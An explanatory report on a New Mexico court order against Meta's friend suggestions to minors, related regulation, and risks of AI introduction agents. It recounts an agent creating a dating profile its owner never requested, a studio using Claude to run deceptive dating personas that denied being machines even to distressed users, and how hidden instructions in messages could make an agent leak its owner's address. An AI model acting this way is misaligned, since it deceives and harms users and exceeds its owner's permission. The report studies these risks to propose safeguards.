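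Biedscheid's decision to leave WhatsApp, Meta's encrypted messaging service, out of the order shows how much weight he gave to introductions. A psychiatrist had testified that social media, including WhatsApp, lets predators from all over target children. But WhatsApp does not recommend content or people, so Biedscheid found that it had not contributed to the nuisance. He also thought the privacy benefits of its encryption outweighed the risk to adolescents. An offender could still move a conversation there after meeting a child on Instagram, but WhatsApp would not have introduced them.

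### Meta's objections and the appeal

At trial, Meta argued that Section 230 made it immune, that its platforms were private services rather than a public resource, and that many other things affect teenagers' mental health. Its experts testified that the research does not definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. Meta also blamed a shortage of police resources for the exploitation. Biedscheid rejected these as defences, though he agreed that other companies and conditions had contributed.

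The dispute over mental health greatly affects the size of the fund but matters much less to paragraph 143, which is based on the evidence about exploitation. Some of that evidence is a weak measure of the problem, such as the employee's remark that People You May Know was responsible for 80% of violating connections. But appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings of fact, so Meta probably has a better chance of winning on legal questions than on factual ones.

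Biedscheid dealt with Section 230 in four paragraphs. He found no binding authority on similar facts and relied on Anderson, Lemmon and the Nevada ruling, none of which concerned introductions between users. That part of his decision does not discuss Force, Dyroff or the Grindr case, which all concerned such introductions. Those rulings came from federal appeals courts elsewhere and do not bind New Mexico's courts, but Meta's lawyers will surely cite them.

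Meta told AFP, "We disagree with the ruling and will appeal" (*Meta ordered to pay US state $567M*). It also plans to appeal the jury's verdict, and Fox Business expects the case to test the limits of Section 230 (*Meta vows appeal of 'landmark' social media verdicts*). New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told reporters that the appeal process could take "months, if not years" (KANW, 2026), and said he would ask the judge to make Meta pay in the meantime.

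The five years stop running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the order gives Meta no deadline to make the changes and covers only children in New Mexico, where Instagram had about 195,000 users aged 13 to 17 in March 2024. Until Meta complies, paragraph 143 matters more as a legal precedent than as protection for those children.

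Two other cases are easy to confuse with this one. In October 2026 another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). In August Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle suits by 48 states, but not New Mexico's or Florida's. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* describes terms on time limits, breaks and notifications, but none on suggestions. PPC Land notes that the settlement leaves the school districts' cases open.

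### Rules made in advance

Biedscheid acknowledged that a court was a poor place to solve some of these problems. He had power over only one company, and predicted that strict age checks on Meta alone would send users to its competitors. He pointed out that legislatures had set the limits in Britain, the European Union and Australia.

Britain has the most specific rule on suggested connections. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act of 2023, and Ofcom's codes on illegal content took effect in March 2025. The codes cover "network expansion prompts", Ofcom's term for suggestions that users add people to their networks. By default, platforms should not show these prompts to children or include children in the prompts that others see. Among services that have a way to identify which users are children, the rule applies to those with a high risk of grooming and to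 large ones with a medium risk.

| | New Mexico order | Ofcom's code |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a child to an adult stranger | Banned | Off by default |
| Suggesting an adult stranger to a child | Not expressly banned | Off by default |
| Suggesting a child to another child | Apparently banned if the account is private | Off by default |
| Who can change a child's defaults | Parent or guardian | The child |
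| Which companies | Meta | Any service that meets the risk and size criteria |

Ofcom's rule covers suggestions in both directions, so it would have stopped Instagram from suggesting the man to the 14-year-old. It also stops platforms from suggesting her classmates unless she changes the setting. A child who changes it loses the protection, and an offender could talk her into doing so. Under the New Mexico order, he would also have to get past a parent. Platforms can depart from the code if they protect children adequately in another way, and Ofcom can fine platforms up to 10% of their worldwide revenue for breaking the Act.

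The EU's Digital Services Act has no equivalent ban, but it requires platforms to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security, and to explain the main factors behind their recommendations. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recommends private accounts for minors by default and advises platforms not to let anyone add a minor to a group without the minor's explicit consent.

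Very large platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling. A news feed could do this by showing the latest posts first, but a friend recommender with no data on the user's contacts or behaviour could suggest little more than famous people.

These platforms must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, and the assessment includes their recommenders. This duty could cover cases that rarely lead to lawsuits. Two card traders who meet through a suggestion have no reason to sue over it, and the people they rob may never learn how they met. A regulator can examine how a platform's suggestions affect whole groups of users without waiting for a victim to trace an injury to a particular suggestion.

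Early enforcement mostly concerned matters other than suggested connections. In October 2025, Ofcom issued its first fine under the UK's Online Safety Act, charging the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests for information. That December, the EU issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, charging X €120 million over misleading verification badges, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. The Commission's investigation of Meta, which began in May 2024, is more relevant because it covers minors' default privacy settings in the design of Meta's recommenders.

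## AI agents that introduce people to each other

Judge Biedscheid's order and Ofcom's code both deal with platforms that show users a row of suggested accounts. By late 2026, people could also meet through an introduction agent, an AI system that decides which people to introduce to each other or negotiates introductions on someone's behalf. These agents generally use a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, so a user can describe in ordinary sentences who they want to meet, and the agent can write to that person.

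### What existed by late 2026

Dating apps have been losing users, and several, including Hinge and Grindr, hope AI matchmakers will bring them back, according to Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026). A newer app, Known, held an event where guests got an envelope revealing whom its AI matchmaker had paired them with, according to South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). The research paper *Love First, Know Later* (2025) proposes having language models act out a relationship between two people before they meet, and reports early tests on speed-dating and divorce data.

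Boardy makes professional introductions. A new user talks to an AI on the phone, and the service then looks for investors, customers or employers the user might want to meet. According to a summary of the terms of service by Solanasis, which was considering Boardy for its own networking, Boardy adds each caller to its matching pool and shows their public LinkedIn details to potential matches before anyone accepts a connection.

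AI people search finds people, but the user has to contact them. In November 2025 LinkedIn began letting paying members in the United States describe the person they were looking for instead of picking job titles and locations from menus. Anyone can also ask an ordinary chatbot to name experts on a subject.

A personal agent acts for one person and may deal with other people's agents. The best known is OpenClaw, free software that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through WhatsApp or Telegram. In early 2026 it led to Moltbook, a social network where agents post, and then to MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their owners.

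### Early incidents

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms because he wanted to see what it could do. Without being asked, the agent made him a MoltMatch profile and began screening potential dates. Luo was looking for love, but he said the profile didn't show who he really was. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report, also describes a popular profile for "June Wu" that used photographs of June Chong, a model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and did not use dating apps.

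Luo had given his agent a broad instruction, which the agent applied to something much more personal, whereas Chong had given no permission. An academic AFP consulted thought someone had probably linked an agent to a fake X account that used Chong's photographs. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a register of AI incidents, recorded both problems in *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). The two cases don't show how common such profiles were. MoltMatch was probably tiny, since "June Wu" was its third most wanted profile with only nine matches.

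Moltbook listed more than 1.6 million agents, but researchers at the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind them, Fortune (2026) reports. One of the researchers, Gal Nagli, said he had told his own agent to register a million users. He also got into a database that held owners' email addresses and private messages between agents. An agent that judged strangers by how many other agents vouched for them would be easy to fool on a site like this.

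The largest known case involved deliberate deception. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a studio had used its AI model, Claude, to build and run more than 20 dating apps. The apps promised users that everyone on them was real, but about three in four of the profiles shown to them were AI characters. Users had to buy credits to keep chatting. In two weeks of April, over 4,700 characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or roughly 94 per person, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report.

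The studio told Claude never to admit to being a machine and paid part-time workers to appear when a user wanted a video call. Most users were not introduced to anyone, because there was no real person to meet. In a few of the conversations Anthropic checked, users mentioned a serious illness or great distress. Claude's internal reasoning identified the possible harm, but the model stayed in character. CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) adds that the studio was based in China and aimed its apps at Americans.

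### How an agent differs from a list of suggestions

Suppose Lena has just moved to a new town and uses an introduction agent instead of Facebook's People You May Know. Facebook's feature works from her contacts, groups and clicks. The agent may also have months of her private messages, in which she says she is lonely and short of money. Tech Policy Press notes that the agent OpenClaw can access its owner's email, files, calendar, browser and financial accounts, and that every four hours it fetches new instructions from the internet and carries them out without telling the owner.

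An agent can also be more persuasive than a list of suggested friends. Facebook might show Lena a photograph of Carl with the words "2 mutual friends". An agent can tell her that Carl lives ten minutes away, also arrived knowing nobody, and could offer her paid work on Saturdays. All of this may be true, and Lena will find it harder to ignore than one photograph in a row of twenty. If Carl sells stolen card numbers, the agent has helped him recruit her.

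Personal agents also differ from Facebook in whom they serve. Facebook ranks suggestions to suit itself, but it has some reason to keep both Lena and Carl as users. An agent that contacts Lena for Carl works only for him. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models negotiated with each other. Giving one of them a warm persona made the other side more satisfied and agreement more likely, but the warm agent got less money than agents that bargained harder. Somebody who wants a meeting more than a good price might choose a warm agent.

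Finally, a platform logs which account it suggested, in what position and whether the user accepted, while an agent's log can include the reasons it gave for an introduction. Those reasons would help an investigator but would also make the log more damaging if it leaked, as Moltbook's private messages did. Personal agents may keep their logs on their owners' computers, where neither a regulator nor the other person can see them. Researchers who studied Instagram could record what it suggested to test accounts, but outsiders cannot collect private messages between agents.

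Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two kinds of system, so the following table gives reasoned expectations, not measurements.

| Known failure of link suggestions | Likely change with an agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting two people who both intend harm | Little change | Both still welcome the introduction |
| Leading an offender to a child | Little change without a fixed rule | The agent still needs reliable ages |
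| Revealing something a person kept private | Worse | The agent can draw on messages as well as contacts |
| Giving people a reason to trust a stranger | Worse | A personal message persuades better than a list of mutual friends |
| Having no information about why someone wants a connection | Better | The agent can ask, although people can lie |
| Showing one person to thousands of strangers | Better | The agent can approach one person at a time |

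One new weakness is that a stranger could hide an instruction in a friendly message to a personal agent, such as a request for its owner's address, and the agent might obey it. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted material and the ability to communicate with outsiders. An agent that makes introductions needs all three, because it has to use facts about its owner, read messages from strangers and reply to them.

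### How language models choose links

A language model has no built-in rule like the Adamic-Adar formula, so researchers have had to test which kinds of connection it tends to choose. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) gave several models descriptions of people in a network and asked each to choose new connections while acting as one of those people.

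In one test, the network had 50 people in two clusters. The models mostly chose people who shared many contacts with them, so new links formed mainly inside each cluster. In a second test, with 200 people, the models preferred people who already had the most links. In a third, each person had a hobby, a location and a favourite colour, and the models matched people by colour about as strongly as by hobby.

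The researchers then used real friendship data from Facebook's early years at American colleges. At Caltech, for instance, a model took the place of each of 769 people and picked from 15 possible friends. Papachristou and Yuan estimated how much each factor affected the choice. In the standard version of such a model, the chance of picking person $j$ is:

$$P(j)=\frac{e^{\theta_H h_j+\theta_C c_j+\theta_D d_j}}{\sum_k e^{\theta_H h_k+\theta_C c_k+\theta_D d_k}}$$

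Here $h_j$ measures how similar person $j$ is to the chooser, $c_j$ how many contacts they share and $d_j$ how popular $j$ is, all on a common scale. The sum covers all 15 candidates. For GPT-4o Mini, the weights were 2.13 for similarity, 0.44 for shared contacts and 0.34 for popularity. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity therefore multiplied a candidate's odds of being chosen by about 8.4, compared with 1.6 for shared contacts and 1.4 for popularity.

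Nearly every model gave similarity the most weight on the Facebook data, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet weighted similarity and shared contacts about equally on the Caltech data. The setting also mattered, since models playing employees in data from a company preferred managers to people of their own rank.

If AI agents strongly prefer to introduce similar people, that could change which harmful communities form. A search through friends of friends could not have connected the isolated Islamic State supporters in Madagascar with those elsewhere. A language model could match such people without any shared contacts by comparing what they had written about themselves. Learned embeddings can already do some of this, but an agent could also write to both people, explaining how much they have in common.

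Politics seems to dominate when models judge similarity. Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, invented 50 Americans with a gender, age, race, religion and party, and had six models choose friends for them. The resulting networks resembled real ones in density and clustering, but had too few friendships across party lines. Where chance would produce 50 cross-party friendships in every 100, Twitter has about 26, according to an earlier study they cite. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 17 when it was shown the friendships formed so far, and nine when it was not. GPT-4o and the larger Llama model produced none.

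When prompted to explain its choices, GPT-3.5 Turbo listed politics as a reason for 87% of them and religion, the next most common factor, for 43%. Adding hobbies did not help, because the model generated stereotyped ones. It gave an interest in "social justice" to 62.5% of the Democrats and 0.2% of the Republicans.

*When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?* (Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues, 2026) shows that the friendships a model generates depend heavily on details a user would never see. The researchers used three versions of GPT-4.1 to generate 192 networks of the same 50 people. Politics usually mattered most in determining who became friends, but age generally mattered most when the model built the whole network at once. Writing the prompt in Hindi sharply changed the effect of religion but left the effect of politics almost unchanged.

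The smallest version of GPT-4.1 differed from the two larger versions on 19% to 24% of all possible links, while the larger two differed from each other on only 9% to 10%. A company that switched to the smallest model to save money could therefore unintentionally change who meets whom.

These experiments used small groups and models that companies have since replaced, and most of the people were invented. Guessing who will become friends is also a different task from finding somebody a plumber. But Papachristou and Yuan found that the newer models they tested had stronger preferences than GPT-3.5, so we cannot assume that better models will solve the problem. They warn that assistants with these preferences could make a few people too prominent and keep information from spreading between groups.

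### Asking a model for names

Studies of expert search come closer to real introductions, because the people are real and researchers can check the answers. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) found in *Whose Name Comes Up?* that models asked to recommend physicists mostly named real scientists but favoured senior and highly cited ones. A student who follows such advice adds to the attention that well-known people already get, much as Twitter's Who to Follow suggestions did for celebrities.

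*Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026) tested 22 models with the same questions twice a day for a month and checked the names they recommended against publication records. Larger models recommended people with closer ties through joint papers than smaller models did, as did proprietary models compared with those anyone can download. A journalist who wants five independent opinions might therefore get five people from the same group of co-authors. Letting Google's Gemini models search the web made the lists less diverse in gender and ethnicity. Making the models' output more random changed the names but hardly changed the kinds of people recommended.

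If a model also names closely connected people when asked about a fringe movement, a newcomer could get the names of several core members by asking one question. Nobody appears to have tested this, and connections between a movement's members are not recorded as clearly as connections between co-authors.

The third study, *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), sent 928,800 queries to 43 models. The results varied with the user's stated country. When that country was Japan, for example, models returned prominent scholars from a narrow range of countries and ethnic groups. Larger models were more accurate but not noticeably better at representing the range of people in a field.

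Models were also poor at following the request. When the researchers asked for ten names instead of one, the share of suggested people who worked in the requested field fell by about 42 percentage points. When asked for junior professors, models often named people who were not junior. Suggesting someone from the wrong field wastes time, but a model that applied an "adults only" restriction as loosely could put a child in danger.

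### Chatbots and shared delusions

A chatbot can also direct people to each other without being asked. Kashmir Hill wrote in The New York Times in June 2025 about people who had developed delusions during long conversations with ChatGPT. Some of them wrote to her and other journalists because the chatbot had told them to reveal what they had discovered. It sent others to experts such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for his warnings about AI.

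This is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can send people with similar delusions to the same person, since the recipients could compare messages. It is not evidence that the senders met each other. The pattern fits the preference for prominent people found in the studies of expert search, because a model that keeps naming the same few experts will send many users to them.

The evidence about forums is weaker. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, published on the discussion site LessWrong in September 2025, draws on public posts by people who believed their chatbots had awakened. Many of these people used the same unusual vocabulary of spirals and recursion, and some had founded forums or copied messages from one person's chatbot to another's.

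The posts show that such communities existed, but not that chatbots sent people there, because members could have found a forum by searching or through a platform's own suggestions. Lopez also looked where believers gathered, and so would have missed anyone who kept the same beliefs to themselves. To show that chatbots steered people to forums, we would need complete conversations in which the chatbot named a forum before the user did. Measuring the steering would also require knowing how often that happened among all users with similar delusions.

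A chatbot might also help form a community without naming a forum. If it teaches the same odd phrases to thousands of users, anyone who searches for one online will find other users who learned it. On present evidence, this is at least as plausible as the chatbot directly steering users to a forum.

### The tenth request

Some introductions look suspicious only when combined with others. Suppose Rafael tells an agent he is thinking of applying for a job at a phone company and wants to talk to someone on its support desk. The agent finds Nadia, who has said she is happy to advise job seekers. Introductions like this are useful, as LinkedIn's experiments on weak ties showed, and any sensible agent would make this one.

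Now suppose this is Rafael's tenth such request in three weeks, each for a different phone company, and he has not applied to any of them. Support staff can often move a customer's number to a new SIM card, which then receives the codes that protect the customer's bank account, so criminals bribe or trick staff into doing this. Rafael's message to Nadia is as polite as his first, but the ten requests together look like a search for an employee who will take a bribe.

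Suppose one in 10,000 of the agent's users is a fraudster, and that a fraudster is three times as likely as an honest user to make a request like this. After one request, the chance that Rafael is a fraudster is about 0.03%. If each request were independent evidence, ten would multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, and raise the chance to about 86%. That is too high, because the requests are not independent: an anxious job seeker who has contacted nine companies may well contact a tenth. Still, ten requests are a good reason to ask Rafael what happened with the other nine.

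An agent with no memory of earlier requests would treat the tenth like the first. Rafael could also have ten accomplices each ask for one introduction. If they all used the same service, its operator could notice that ten new users who knew each other had asked for the same kind of contact. If they used ten personal agents on ten computers, no one outside the group would see all ten requests.

### Safeguards that follow from known failures

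An agent should get consent from both people before revealing either's identity to the other. People You May Know showed a man the surname and job title that a woman had kept from him on Tinder. An agent could instead ask each person whether they want to meet an unnamed stranger, and exchange names only after both agree. It would have to describe the stranger vaguely, because an unusual job, such as restoring harpsichords, could identify someone. Luo's case suggests that consent should come from the person, not their agent, and that a general instruction to join some platforms shouldn't count as consent.

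Ordinary software should enforce rules about who may be introduced to whom by removing forbidden pairs before the language model sees any candidates. Instagram suggested minors to groomers when nothing in its system ruled out such pairs. A written instruction telling the model not to introduce adults to children is not enough, because models only loosely follow requests for people in a particular field or at a particular level of seniority. The software would still need reliable ages, which personal agents from different companies have no common way to check.

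The same software can keep apart people who have blocked each other. If a violent man asks for an introduction to his former partner, the agent should give the same answer it gives when someone is busy, so that he cannot tell whether she uses the service. Someone in hiding would have to tell Facebook whom she was hiding from, but an agent on her own computer could keep that name there. This protects her only if the agent is secure, and software that accepts new instructions from the internet every few hours may not be.

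Each introduction should also have a stated purpose that both people can see. Instagram's suggestions could not consider why an adult followed children. People will lie about their purpose, as the dating studio lied about its users, but the other person can check a stated purpose. Nadia, for example, can ask Rafael which job he is applying for. A stated purpose also limits what the agent needs to reveal, since Nadia doesn't need to know that Rafael is divorced.

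Finally, whoever runs the agent should examine the groups that its introductions create. An average over all users would have hidden what Instagram was suggesting to groomers. Average satisfaction could also hide harmful introductions, because two fraudsters who meet through the agent may well rate it highly. The operator could instead look for groups whose members met mainly through the agent and then drew complaints or fraud reports.

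To do this, the operator would need to keep a record of the two accounts, the date, the stated purpose and any later complaint, but not the conversation. It could then link Rafael's ten requests if he made them all through one service. To detect a ring that used several services, companies would have to share some of their records, and the exposure of Moltbook's database is a reason to share as little as possible.

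### The case against heavy screening

An operator could go much further and have a model read every message, score every user and refuse anyone who seemed risky. The first objection is privacy, because to catch Rafael this way, the agent would also have to read the conversations of the other 9,999 people. Some of them wanted to meet someone with the same illness or sexuality, and a leak could hurt more people than the screening protected.

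Bias is another problem, because a model that gives politics too much weight when choosing friends may also do so when deciding who looks dangerous. If the language of the prompt changes how the model treats religion, two equally harmless people could get different decisions because one of them writes in Hindi. The experiments tested only friendships, so bias in refusals is unproven, but it is a risk to check before using such a system.

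Screening could also exclude the people who most need introductions. A lonely person often has few friends to vouch for them, may write awkwardly and may have to ask many times. A widower who wants a tenth introduction after nine disappointing meetings has made as many requests as Rafael. But Rafael's contacts all have the same valuable access to other people's phone numbers, so a rule should consider whom someone asks to meet as well as how often they ask.

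The widower would probably keep searching if he were refused. The studio's fake dating apps accepted anyone who could pay, including people who were ill or in distress. An agent that is unsure about him could suggest a group meal in a public place instead of giving him a stranger's number. The other guests could get to know him before deciding whether to tell him their surnames.
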